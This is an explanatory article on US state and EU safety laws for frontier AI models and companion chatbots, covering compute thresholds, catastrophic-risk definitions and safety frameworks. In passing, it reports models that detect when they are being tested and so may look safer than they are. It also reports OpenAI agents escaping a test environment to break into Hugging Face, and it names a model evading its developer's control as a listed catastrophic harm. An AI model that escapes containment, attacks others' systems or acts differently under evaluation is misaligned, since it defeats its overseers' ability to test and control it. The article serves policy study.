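# Safety laws for frontier AI models and AI companion chatbots

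## The two kinds of law and where they stand

Since 2025, lawmakers, mostly in American states, have passed separate sets of safety laws for frontier AI models and AI companion chatbots. The frontier model laws address catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack with no human in charge. They require the companies that train the most capable models to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the authorities. The companion chatbot laws address harm to users, especially children and teenagers who treat the chatbot as a friend. They require the companies that offer these chatbots to watch for talk of suicide, remind users that no human is replying and, under the newest statutes, keep certain features away from minors.

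States have done most of the regulating because Congress has done little, Levy (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*. California and New York now have laws on both frontier models and companion chatbots. Illinois has a frontier model law, and the European Union's AI Act covers the most capable models.

### Models and companions

A general-purpose model is software trained on a very large body of text, images or other data. It can write, translate, program or converse without engineers building a separate system for each task. Training adjusts a vast set of numbers, called the model's weights, until the outputs are good. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) uses the researchers' term, foundation model, and stresses that such a model takes a great deal of data and computing power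 to make but can then be used in many different applications. EU law calls this a general-purpose AI model.

Frontier models are the most capable AI models at a given time. In March 2025 they included Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3, which newer models have long since surpassed. Because a list of named models would go out of date, the American laws use a proxy for capability that a company can calculate. They define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. A company that trains such a model is a frontier developer, and one with revenue above a set threshold is a large frontier developer, with heavier duties.

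A companion chatbot is a product that has a general-purpose AI model as one component. The operator, the company that offers the chatbot to the public, uses its own model or one it pays to use over the internet. It writes standing instructions that give the model a name and a personality, stores notes on past conversations so that the character appears to remember the user, and puts the result in an app. These products offer relationships that include friendship, romance and something like therapy, according to *New State AI Companion Chatbot Laws Impose Safety Standards*, a guide by the law firm Carpenter Wellington that distinguishes them from chatbots built only for tasks. The same model may also be used in other kinds of products, such as a programming assistant.

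One company can therefore be subject to both kinds of law. The frontier laws apply to OpenAI because it trains frontier models, and the companion laws apply in any state whose definition of a companion covers its chatbot, ChatGPT. Of the two kinds, only the companion laws apply to a start-up that builds a companion app on another company's model. In October 2026 eight states sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had hurt children and deceived adults; Levy notes that they relied on ordinary consumer protection law.

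### Statutes, drafts and voluntary rules

News reports often call all of these measures "AI laws", though many are not legally binding. A statute is binding, and in the American states it is a bill that both chambers have passed and the governor has signed. People usually still call it by its bill number, such as "SB 53" (Senate Bill 53) for what is now part of California's Business and Professions Code. In New York, the governor may sign a bill on the understanding that legislators will pass agreed corrections the next year, in what is called a chapter amendment.

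An introduced bill is a proposal before a legislature. For example, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act* would require both frontier developers and large chatbot providers to publish a plan covering public safety and child protection. Illinois later enacted a frontier law, SB 315, that contains no chatbot duties. A discussion draft is text that a legislator circulates for comment before introducing it as a bill. The federal proposals to regulate frontier models have all stopped at one of these two stages.

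An executive order is an instruction from a president to federal agencies, and the next president can cancel it. President Trump cancelled President Biden's order on AI safety, Executive Order 14110. Trump's own orders have set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and a voluntary scheme for testing models before release. In a voluntary accord, companies make promises that no court will enforce as a statute. Twenty companies signed one such accord, the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments, in May 2024.

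A European Union regulation, such as the AI Act, binds companies in every member state without national parliaments having to pass their own laws. A code of practice accompanies the Act and describes one way to meet its general duties. Developers may choose not to sign the code, but they must then show by other means that they comply with the Act.

### From SB 1047 to three frontier statutes

The American line of frontier laws begins with SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener that passed the California legislature in 2024. It would have placed duties on model developers, companies that supply computing power and auditors, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier rules by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute. It would also have required developers to have a "kill switch" that could shut a model down completely.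 AI companies fought the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

Newsom objected to the bill rather than to regulation itself. He complained that it lacked an empirical analysis of where AI systems were heading, and wrote that any workable framework "needs to keep pace with the technology itself", a line the California State Assembly reproduced in a committee analysis the following year. He then asked three scholars, Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley, to lead a working group on a better framework.

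The group published its final report, the California Report on Frontier AI Policy, on 17 June 2025. Bommasani and colleagues took no position on any bill. They argued that law should begin by producing evidence, because experts disagree about how likely severe harms are, the science of testing models is immature, and companies disclose too little for outsiders to judge. Under their "trust but verify" approach, developers, who know their systems best, publish accounts of what they do about safety, while protected whistleblowers, outside evaluators and reports of harm after release help others check those accounts. Bommasani and colleagues also argued that legislators need not wait for a disaster, since modelling, simulation and the history of other industries count as evidence too. This matters a good deal for laws against catastrophes, because there are few past cases to cite.

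Wiener's second attempt, SB 53, became the first state frontier law when Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025. The legislature cited the California Report in its findings (*California SB 53*, 2025, in AGORA, an online archive of AI legislation). The act introduced most of the terms that later laws share. A large frontier developer must publish a safety framework, its written plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk. Any frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a model. It must also report safety incidents, such as a loss of control that injures someone, to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES).

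The California State Assembly called SB 53 "a very light-touch approach", and the law relies more on trusting developers than on checking them. According to CSIS, legislators added a mandatory outside check to the bill in July 2025 but removed it before the final vote. The final bill kept whistleblower protections, incident reports and possible lawsuits by the Attorney General. It also made it compulsory to publish safety frameworks, which the legislature acknowledged in its findings the major developers already did voluntarily, though it objected that the information was uneven.

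New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December, according to Pozza, Scott and White, but only after legislators had agreed to rewrite it. In her signing memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the bill put broad obligations on large models "without adequate specificity". The amendment she signed on 27 March 2026, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, repeals the article that the December act created and replaces it with one that follows California's, in many places word for word.

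Illinois came third, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026) describes the aim as a national standard driven by the states. SB 315 copies the shared definitions and restores the yearly independent audit that California had dropped, in which an outside body checks whether the developer obeys the law.

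*Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) argues that the three statutes already amount to a national standard in practice, since a developer that sells across the country will operate in all three states. The acts' nearly identical definitions of a frontier model and a catastrophic risk support this view. The states still differ on audits and reporting deadlines, so a developer that wants a single procedure has to meet the strictest state's requirement on each point.

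According to CSIS, the most demanding bills failed, and the ones that became law resembled what the industry was already doing. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that compulsory transparency is the right place to start with a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. A less flattering reading is that the states have mostly required what the largest companies had already accepted. The Illinois audit is the clearest exception so far.

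While drafting the AI Act, EU legislators responded to ChatGPT by adding rules for general-purpose models. They enacted the regulation in June 2024, before any American state had a frontier AI law, and the model rules have applied since 2 August 2025. According to CSIS, these rules cover more models than any American state law does, and more kinds of harm, including large-scale manipulation and violations of rights.

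### From suicide protocols to bans on features

The companion laws have a shorter history and a different kind of justification. In SB 53, the California legislature expressed "concern" about what advanced systems might become able to do. Supporters of the companion laws point to injuries that they say have already happened. The New York State Senate's *State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Introduces Bill*, which announced her child-safety bill, cites "tragic outcomes" among young users. The debate over companion laws is therefore largely about whether a chatbot caused the harm, whereas people debating frontier laws disagree largely about how likely harm is.

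New York passed the first companion law almost unnoticed, as Part U of a budget bill reproduced in AGORA's *New York Senate Bill S3008C*. The law took effect on 5 November 2025. Its core section, the New York State Senate's *Prohibitions and requirements* (2025), bars operators from providing an AI companion unless they have a protocol for detecting expressions of suicidal thoughts or self-harm and referring the user to a crisis service. Operators must also disclose that the user is talking to an AI, as Mitrani explains in *New York’s AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect*. California's SB 243, which Newsom signed in October 2025, is similar but adds a private right of action, which lets an injured person sue under the statute without waiting for a public authority.

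Those two laws mainly require operators to warn users and refer them to help. The laws of autumn 2026 go further and regulate how chatbots behave towards minors. In September Newsom signed bills on children's internet use, including limits on the length of chatbot sessions, according to Lecher (2026) in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*. Levy reports that chatbot developers must assess the risks to children, show what they did to remove them and submit to an independent audit. California legislators thus accepted an outside check on children's chatbots a year after they removed a similar one from SB 53.

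New York's second companion law came on 28 October 2026. Gonzalez developed it with Attorney General Letitia James's office and Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group. It forbids twelve categories of chatbot feature for users under 18, including pretending to be human and encouraging self-harm. The ban works only if operators know which users are under 18, so the law also requires age assurance, which means any method of estimating or verifying a user's age. LaCasse, in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*, pointed out that companies had little time to prepare, since the law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

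### The main instruments in December 2026

RAISE and the Illinois act also take effect that day. Until then, SB 53 is the only American frontier statute in force. Some of a law's duties can start years after it is enacted or takes effect. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* was signed in July 2026 and takes effect in January 2027, but it does not require a safety framework and audit until January 2028.

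| Instrument | Status | Date of effect | Who enforces or checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Frontier models** | | | |
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | In force | 2 August 2025; fines possible from 2 August 2026 | European Commission |
| California SB 53 | In force | 1 January 2026 | Attorney General sues; Cal OES receives reports |
| New York RAISE Act | Enacted | 1 January 2027 | Attorney General sues; an office in the Department of Financial Services receives reports and makes rules |
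| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted | 1 January 2027; safety framework and audit from 1 January 2028 | Attorney General sues; the state emergency management agency receives reports |
| **Companion chatbots** | | | |
| New York AI companion law (Article 47) | In force | 5 November 2025 | Attorney General |
| California SB 243 | In force | 1 January 2026 | Injured persons, by private suit |
| California chatbot law for minors (September 2026) | Enacted | 1 January 2027, unless the act sets another date | Independent auditors check compliance |
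| New York law on unsafe companion features for minors (S9051B) | Enacted | 1 January 2027 | Attorney General |

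## Which developers and which harms the frontier laws cover

The American frontier laws cover a company based on how much computation it used to train a model, and its revenue determines how many duties it has. Both tests are harder to apply than to write, because developers can now improve a model with little extra training, and the company that changes a model may not be the one that built it.

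### The thresholds

SB 53, in the text that AGORA reproduces, defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained using more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps, such as one multiplication). The model must also be trained on a broad data set and suit a wide range of tasks, so the law does not cover a system that only forecasts the weather, however large it is. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained or started to train a frontier model, whether or not they release it.

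A frontier developer is a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates had combined gross revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. An affiliate is a company that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or has the same controlling owner. Only large frontier developers must publish a safety framework.

New York and Illinois use the same two figures. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which contains the rewritten RAISE Act, covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. It exempts New York universities to the extent that they do academic research.

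The EU's compute threshold is ten times lower and has a different legal effect. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, the law presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" once its training compute exceeds 10^25 operations. The law classifies such a model as a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk, and its developer has extra duties regardless of revenue.

A developer can contest the presumption. The European Commission's *Article 52* gives the developer two weeks to notify the Commission after a model meets the condition, or after the developer learns that it will. The developer may then argue that the model does not present systemic risk. The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) put the burden of proof on the developer and rule out the argument that safeguards have already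 dealt with the danger. The developer's duties continue while the Commission decides. A better argument is that the model has fallen behind the most advanced models, because high-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed theirs, and the Commission does not treat that level as fixed.

The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* lists the first criteria as the number of parameters, the data and the training compute. Hannes Snellman's *Chapter V* reproduces a passage of the Act that adds the number of users, the model's autonomy and the tools it can use. The three state laws rely only on a compute threshold of 10^26, so state officials can't extend them to a dangerous model below it, and developers can't get a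 model above it exempted by showing that it is harmless.

### Calculating training compute

The usual estimate of a language model's training compute is C = 6ND, where N is the number of parameters (the model's weights) and D is the number of training tokens (the fragments of words that the model reads). The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to correct the parameters takes about four more. The European Commission gives the same formula for dense models, which use every parameter on every token. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, and for those N is the number of active parameters.

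Suppose Model A has 500 billion active parameters and its developer trains it on 40 trillion tokens. Its training compute is 6 × (5 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13), or 1.2 × 10^26. Model B is the same size, but its developer uses only 20 trillion tokens, which gives 6 × 10^25.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | California, New York and Illinois | EU presumption of systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1.2 × 10^26 | Frontier model | Applies |
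| Model B | 6 × 10^25 | Below the line | Applies |
| Model B after 4.5 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning by its developer | 1.05 × 10^26 | Frontier model | Applies |

Model B can cross the line because all three states count later training as well as the first run. Later training includes fine-tuning, which is further training on selected examples, and reinforcement learning, in which the developer rewards the model for good results. Model B's developer reaches 10^26 operations if this later training takes 4 × 10^25, or 40% of the total. That share would have been unusual in mid-2025. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) cited estimates that work after the first run took 10 to 20% of a model's training compute, though many observers expected the share to rise. California's and New York's definitions also cover a developer that "intends to use"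 the computing power, so a company could become a frontier developer when it commits to a large programme of reinforcement learning.

Developers can also estimate compute from their hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they run, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieve. In one of the European Commission's examples, an H100 chip has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second and runs at half of that. At that rate, 10^26 operations take about 56 million chip-hours, or a little over three weeks on 100,000 chips. Developers have to reserve that much hardware in advance, so a compute threshold has the advantage that they usually know before training whether the law will apply.

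The total still depends on which computation one counts. Developers often train a model on synthetic data, meaning text that another model has written. If that text is private, the European Commission counts all the computation used to generate it, so if a company generates 100 samples and keeps ten, all 100 count. The Commission does not count safety testing, failed experiments or the training of auxiliary models that score the main model's answers. The state definitions contain no such rules. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that those definitions also leave open how to treat a run that crashes and restarts, or a model that goes on learning after release.

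These details matter most for models near the compute threshold. The Commission accepts an estimate that is accurate to within 30%. For Model A, that margin runs from 0.84 × 10^26 to 1.56 × 10^26, which includes California's threshold of 10^26, so an estimate the Commission would accept would not settle whether Model A is a frontier model in California.

### Distilled, modified and low-revenue models

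In distillation, a developer trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a large "teacher". Suppose Model A's developer uses it to generate 10 trillion tokens and trains a 50-billion-parameter student on them. Training the student takes 3 × 10^24 operations, which is below every threshold. Generating the tokens takes about 10^25 more, since Model A only makes predictions and its parameters are not updated. On the Commission's reading, the student's total is 1.3 × 10^25, so the EU presumption applies. If the developer makes the tokens public, the operations used to generate them no longer count, and the student falls below the EU threshold. The 1.2 × 10^26 operations used to train Model A do not count in either case.

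The student is not a frontier model in any of the three states, even if they count the compute used to generate the tokens. Its developer is still a frontier developer because of Model A, but probably owes no transparency report on the student. The states also require a report on a "substantially modified version" of a frontier model. A regulator might argue that the student is one, but that phrase poorly describes a model trained from scratch.

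This matters because small models can be very capable. Ball and Ramakrishnan noted that OpenAI's o3-mini matched its full-size o1 in mathematics and coding, even though o3-mini came out only a few months later and probably took less than 10^26 operations to train. Both models are now old, but the technique behind o3-mini is still current.

An open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, could become a frontier model without having a frontier developer. Suppose Model B's developer releases it openly, and a second company trains its own copy further with 5 × 10^25 operations of reinforcement learning. The two stages total 1.1 × 10^26 operations, so the result appears to be a frontier model. But California and New York define a frontier developer by the computing power that the person itself used or intends to use, and neither company reached 10^26. The bill text from the Illinois General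 Assembly refers to a person who trains a frontier model "using computing power that meets the technical specifications", which suggests the same result but leaves more room for dispute.

Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes responsible for the new version if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. For Model B, a third is 2 × 10^25, so the second company is well over the threshold and must notify the Commission. A company that cannot find out or estimate the original figure uses a third of 10^25 instead. The Commission expected few modifications to be this large. A company that removes a model's safeguards with a short round of fine-tuning would use far less than a third, so under this rule the modified version would have no provider of its own.

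The last case is a start-up that has raised $5 billion from investors, has $40 million in sales and trains Model A. In the three states it is a frontier developer but not a large one, so it does not need a safety framework, even though its model is as dangerous as it would be if a richer company had trained it. If its revenue passes $500 million during 2027, it becomes a large frontier developer in 2028. An investor's revenue counts toward that threshold only if the investor controls the start-up. In the EU the start-up would have the full set of duties from the beginning.

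California's legislators knew about this gap. They wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, but acknowledged in the act's findings that these companies' models might later pose significant catastrophic risk and require new legislation. That may happen soon. Bommasani and colleagues cited R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, as evidence that the compute needed for a given level of performance was falling.

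Fixed thresholds also catch more models every year as computing gets cheaper. *What Are Frontier AI Models?* (Sexton, 2026) cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI that at least 30 models had passed 10^25 by June 2025, but only a handful had passed 10^26. Epoch projected that 239 models would be above 10^26 by 2030. Most of those will not be frontier models in the ordinary sense. The EU Commission can change its threshold, but the version of the Act dated 27 July 2026 still uses 10^25. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them.

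### Regulating companies instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan think legislators are measuring the wrong thing. They propose entity-based regulation, in which a law applies to a company based on its characteristics or spending. Their sample trigger would cover a company that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year or plans to do so in the current one.

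They argue in part that training compute has become a worse guide to capability. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1 instead of the much larger successor to GPT-4 that many people had predicted. o1 did better mainly because it had learned to reason at length before answering, and it improved further when it had more time to reason. Training thresholds do not count the computing power used for this reasoning. A company can also run dozens of small models together on one task. Sexton similarly warns that agents such as OpenAI's Codex, which connect a model to software tools, may be more dangerous than the models inside them, and that rules about models do not cover these agents.

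The other part concerns dangers that do not come from any one model. A developer may fail to protect a secret training method, hire someone who sabotages its safety systems, or quietly abolish the committee that approves risky decisions. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare frontier developers with banks, which American law regulates largely as institutions because their products change quickly and a failure inside the firm can suddenly make a safe product unsafe. Regulating companies also avoids having to decide when a modified model is a new one. The developer would report at regular intervals on whatever it had trained or was using.

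One objection is that companies could split their spending among subsidiaries to avoid the rules. The reply is that courts and regulators already treat firms under common control as one, and that with so few frontier developers, any such attempt would be obvious. A harder objection is that dangerous capabilities may spread to companies that spend much less than $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer to this, and argue only that the leading developers would still need rules of their own.

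They also give little weight to the difficulty of applying their sample definition, which covers research meant to produce reasoning "comparable to or surpassing that of typical human cognition". A large technology company would have to decide which of its engineers, data centres and experiments serve that aim, and its accountants would have as much room for argument as engineers now have in counting operations. Revenue is much easier to check, but it is a poor measure of how dangerous a company's work is.

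Sexton prefers a third approach, in which experts could update the definition of a frontier model according to what models can do. This would cover small, efficient models that the other two approaches miss. But as Ball and Ramakrishnan point out, it would also give developers a reason not to look for dangerous abilities, since finding one would bring them under the law. This objection is serious as long as governments depend on developers for most of what they know about the models.

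The state laws already combine rules based on the model with rules based on the company. A company is covered if it develops a certain kind of model, its duties depend on its revenue, and a large developer's safety framework must address company-wide matters such as cybersecurity and internal governance. Ball and Ramakrishnan call a design of this general kind a sensible intermediate step. Replacing the revenue test with a spending test would extend the large developers' duties to well-funded start-ups without changing the rest of the structure.

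### What counts as a catastrophic risk

All three states define catastrophic risk in almost the same words. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to one of two results: death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage to property. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does at least one of the following:

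- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

Whether a harm meets the definition depends on how it happens as well as how large it is. Suppose a criminal directs a frontier model step by step through an attack on a power grid, and more than 50 people die. The case seems to fall outside the definition because a human supervised the attack and the model stayed under its user's control. The same deaths would count if the criminal had given the model a target and left it to work alone. Assistance with weapons can count even when a human is in charge.

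Three kinds of risk do not count: those from information that people can find in substantially similar form outside a foundation model, those from lawful federal government activity, and those from a model combined with other software, unless the model materially contributed to the harm. Under the New York State Senate's text, a fall in share value is also not property damage, so it does not count toward the $1 billion threshold.

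The exclusion for public information reflects what Bommasani and colleagues call marginal risk, the danger a model adds to what search engines and other older tools already pose. The exclusion makes sense for isolated facts, but less clearly for a model that helps a novice work out why an experiment failed, because the diagnosis may not be public even if each fact is in a textbook. A court could decide that such help is more than "information" and so falls outside the exclusion.

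The EU's term is "systemic risk". The Act's definition, as quoted by the European Commission, covers risks that are specific to the most advanced models and have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of a model's reach or because of foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The impact must be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", meaning through the many products that use the model. The definition sets no casualty figure and lists no pathways to harm. The Commission's online guide gives loss of control and threats to fundamental rights as examples of systemic risk.

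A model that slowly distorts millions of people's view of an election could therefore present a systemic risk under European law. It would not present a catastrophic risk under California law, because there is no single incident, mass injury or listed pathway. The broader European definition creates more uncertainty because developers must judge what is significant for society as a whole, while California's definition includes a threshold of more than 50 casualties.

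### The argument for special duties

Frontier developers already have to obey criminal law and may have to pay for harm they cause through carelessness. The argument for further duties is that their models are becoming more capable of dangerous things, that some of the resulting harm could never be undone, that developers know far more about the danger than anyone else, and that lawsuits come too late.

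Evidence of frontier models' capabilities grew quickly in 2025. Bommasani and colleagues report that OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists. In May, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with extra safeguards because it could not rule out that without them the model could help people make weapons. Google found that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed the company's early-warning level for cyberattacks. By spring 2026, according to Sexton, Anthropic and OpenAI were giving only selected organisations access to their latest models because the models were so good at finding ways into computer systems.

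Critics answer that the risk is still speculative. Doing well on a test is different from making a weapon, which also takes materials, equipment and practical skill. Bommasani and colleagues found that, among experts who read the same evidence in 2025, some thought such harms were decades away and others thought they could arrive within months. Most of the alarming results also came from the developers themselves. These are good reasons to doubt the risk from biological weapons, where the evidence above consists of test results and precautions. They have been weaker for cyberattacks since July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A break-in is far less serious than 50 deaths, but this one showed that AI agents can attack another company's computers.

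Some harms from frontier AI could be irreversible, because nobody can recall a virus or a set of model weights that strangers have copied. Illinois Senate Democrats quote SB 315's sponsor, Senator Mary Edly-Allen, who wanted safeguards in place "before a preventable catastrophe occurs". But the same argument applies to almost any powerful technology, and rules can do lasting damage too. The *International AI Safety Report*, which Bommasani and colleagues quote, describes an evidence dilemma in which early measures may turn out to be useless and late ones may be impossible. Sexton, who supports regulation, warns that a "punitive dragnet" would drive innovation elsewhere and help China.

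That warning is a weak objection to laws that mainly require companies to publish plans and report incidents. The premise that a catastrophe would be irreversible is a bigger problem for these laws, because requiring a company to publish its plan does not stop it from carrying out a bad one. If the premise is true, it supports stronger powers than the three states have given themselves. The case for their actual laws depends more on what developers know.

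Developers run the tests, see the failures and decide what to publish. Legislators in New York and California found that voluntary disclosure had been uneven. Bommasani and colleagues argue that governments do badly when an industry holds most of the evidence. They point to the tobacco industry, which suppressed independent research, and to oil companies whose internal documents described the risks of climate change. They do not accuse AI companies of the same conduct.

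A sceptic can reply that developers do not understand their models very well either, and cannot disclose what they have not discovered. Sexton describes the new abilities of frontier models as unpredictable, and Bommasani and colleagues cite evidence that models can often detect when someone is testing them, which could make a dangerous model look safe. Some scholars also speak of "transparency washing", in which companies publish a great deal and change nothing. Bommasani and colleagues accept that disclosure alone guarantees neither accountability nor compensation. They reply that much of the information already exists inside companies and costs little to share, and that journalists, researchers and officials can use it.

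The last premise is that ordinary liability comes too late, because courts award money after someone has been harmed. Money cannot bring back the dead, and a start-up with $40 million in sales could not pay for $1 billion in damage. A company that expects to go bankrupt after either a large disaster or a much larger one has little financial reason to care which occurs.

Defenders of liability answer that it also works before an accident, because companies and their insurers take care to avoid lawsuits. The duty to take reasonable care already applies to AI developers, as Ball and Ramakrishnan note, and it adapts to new technology without anyone counting computing operations. But the threat of a lawsuit deters best when a victim can show what the developer knew and failed to do. Published safety plans and incident reports would supply some of that evidence, so liability and laws that require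 these documents may support each other more than the debate suggests.

Even someone who accepts all four premises can object to the states' choice of which harms to cover. An incident that seriously injures 40 people and destroys $900 million of property is not catastrophic under these laws. Nor are 100,000 separate frauds of $20,000 each, because the $2 billion in losses does not come from a single incident. The *International AI Safety Report*, as Bommasani and colleagues summarise it, found clear and established evidence of harm from scams, sexual images made without consent, bias and violations of privacy. It found growing but unclear evidence for AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control, and the frontier laws deal almost entirely with these less certain harms.

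Supporters can argue that other laws suit the smaller harms better. Sexton cites the federal Take It Down Act, which punishes people who distribute intimate images without consent and does not regulate the underlying model. Scams also don't usually require a frontier model, so a law for frontier developers would miss most scammers' tools. This is a fair defence of a narrow law if legislators also pass the other laws. It is weaker for the incident with 40 injured people, because the model, the developer and the failure may be exactly the kinds that legislators wrote the frontier laws to address.

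## Publishing a safety framework and reporting on each model

California's SB 53 requires each large frontier developer to write, publish and follow its own plan for managing catastrophic risk. The law lets the developer decide how much risk a model may pose rather than setting a limit, and the Attorney General can sue a developer that departs from its plan. People disagree about how useful it is to enforce commitments that companies write themselves.

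### What a safety framework contains

The act, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists ten topics that the framework must address. For the central ones, the developer must define thresholds, the levels of capability at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk, and explain how it determines whether a model has reached one. It must also describe the mitigations it applies in response, and how it reviews those mitigations and the test results before releasing the model or using it extensively inside the company.

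For example, a developer might set a threshold at the point where a model can guide a biology graduate through making a known pathogen. To mitigate the risk, the developer might use a filter to block such requests and limit who can use the model until the filter passes its tests.

The framework must also cover how the developer uses outside assessors, protects unreleased model weights from thieves and from its own staff, and responds to safety incidents. The developer must describe the internal governance that ensures all this is carried out, and how it takes account of national and international standards and industry practice. It must also explain what prompts it to update the framework, and how it decides that a model has changed enough to need a new transparency report.

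The tenth matter is internal use, including the danger that a model evades its oversight mechanisms. It is on the list because a model can do damage before customers have access to it. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face had escaped from a test environment, according to Gao's (2026) Chinese-language report for the business outlet Yicai, *EU AI regulation enters the "substantive enforcement" stage*.

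The developer must describe how it "approaches" each matter, which is weak wording. For example, it has to describe its approach to outside assessment, but the act does not appear to require it to hire an assessor. A developer could probably comply by promising outside testing "where we judge it useful".

The developer must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. The act does not require the developer to publish before the change takes effect, so a company could apparently loosen a threshold, release a model the next day and publish the justification a few weeks later.

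### The transparency report and the summaries for Cal OES

Every frontier developer must publish a basic transparency report when it releases a model. The report gives the company's website, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions on use. It could fit on one page and does not have to mention any dangers.

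A large frontier developer must add summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, how much outside evaluators took part, and the other steps it took under its framework. It can put these in a system card, the technical document that leading developers already publish with a new model.

Release means making the model available to a third party.
Giving it to someone mainly so they can develop or evaluate it does not count, so a developer does not have to report on a model that only its own staff and outside testers use. The public may therefore learn nothing about a company's most capable model while the company keeps it in-house.

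The summaries for Cal OES partly fill that gap. A large frontier developer must summarize "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use and send the summary to the office every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer chooses. These summaries are exempt from California's public records law. The framework has to describe how the developer assesses this risk, so a developer that skipped the assessments would be violating its own framework, even though the word "any", read alone, would let it send no summary.

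Developers may redact the documents they publish, without prior approval, to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years.

The act also forbids frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large frontier developers also must not make such statements about whether they are following their frameworks. A statement made in good faith that was reasonable in the circumstances is not a violation. The start-up from the previous section, with $40 million in sales, has to publish the basic report and obey the ban on misleading statements, but the act's penalty clause applies only to large frontier developers.

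### Where New York and Illinois differ

New York's law lists the same ten matters, but a developer must describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one (New York State Senate, 2026). The state's Attorney General could use that wording to challenge a one-line answer. The developer also cannot set its own schedule for internal-use summaries, which are due every three months unless the new office in the Department of Financial Services agrees to a different schedule.

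The larger difference is that this office can write rules. It may consider requiring further reports or publications, including information after an incident, and it may have developers send it their frameworks directly. California's act gives no agency a comparable power, so tightening the requirements there would take new legislation.

New York also requires a large frontier developer to file a disclosure statement before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state. The statement lists the company's name, offices, contacts and main owners, including anyone who holds 5% or more of the company if it is private. The developer must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the facts change.

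Illinois requires a similar filing, renewed yearly. Its framework requirement, which uses California's softer wording, starts in 2028. The text from the Illinois General Assembly does not delay transparency reports, so developers seem to have to publish them from 1 January 2027. For that first year, Illinois will require summaries of assessments made under a framework that California already requires but Illinois does not yet.

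Large developers in Illinois must also provide their risk summaries in a machine-readable format, so that outsiders can check claims about models more easily. A researcher could compare results across companies by computer instead of searching through system cards. The benefit will be small if companies run different tests.

### The European Code of Practice

A developer that signs the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice promises its regulator much more than SB 53 requires, but it may tell the public less. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out these commitments in its safety and security chapter, which applies only to models with systemic risk.

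A developer that signs the Code sorts risks into tiers in its framework. It states which level of risk it will accept and why, what safeguards each tier calls for, and when it expects to have a model above the highest tier it has reached so far. Before release, it identifies the model's systemic risks, analyses them and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and assesses the risks again. The signatory has to conclude in writing that the risk is acceptable and defend that conclusion, whereas a Californian developer has to describe how it makes such decisions.

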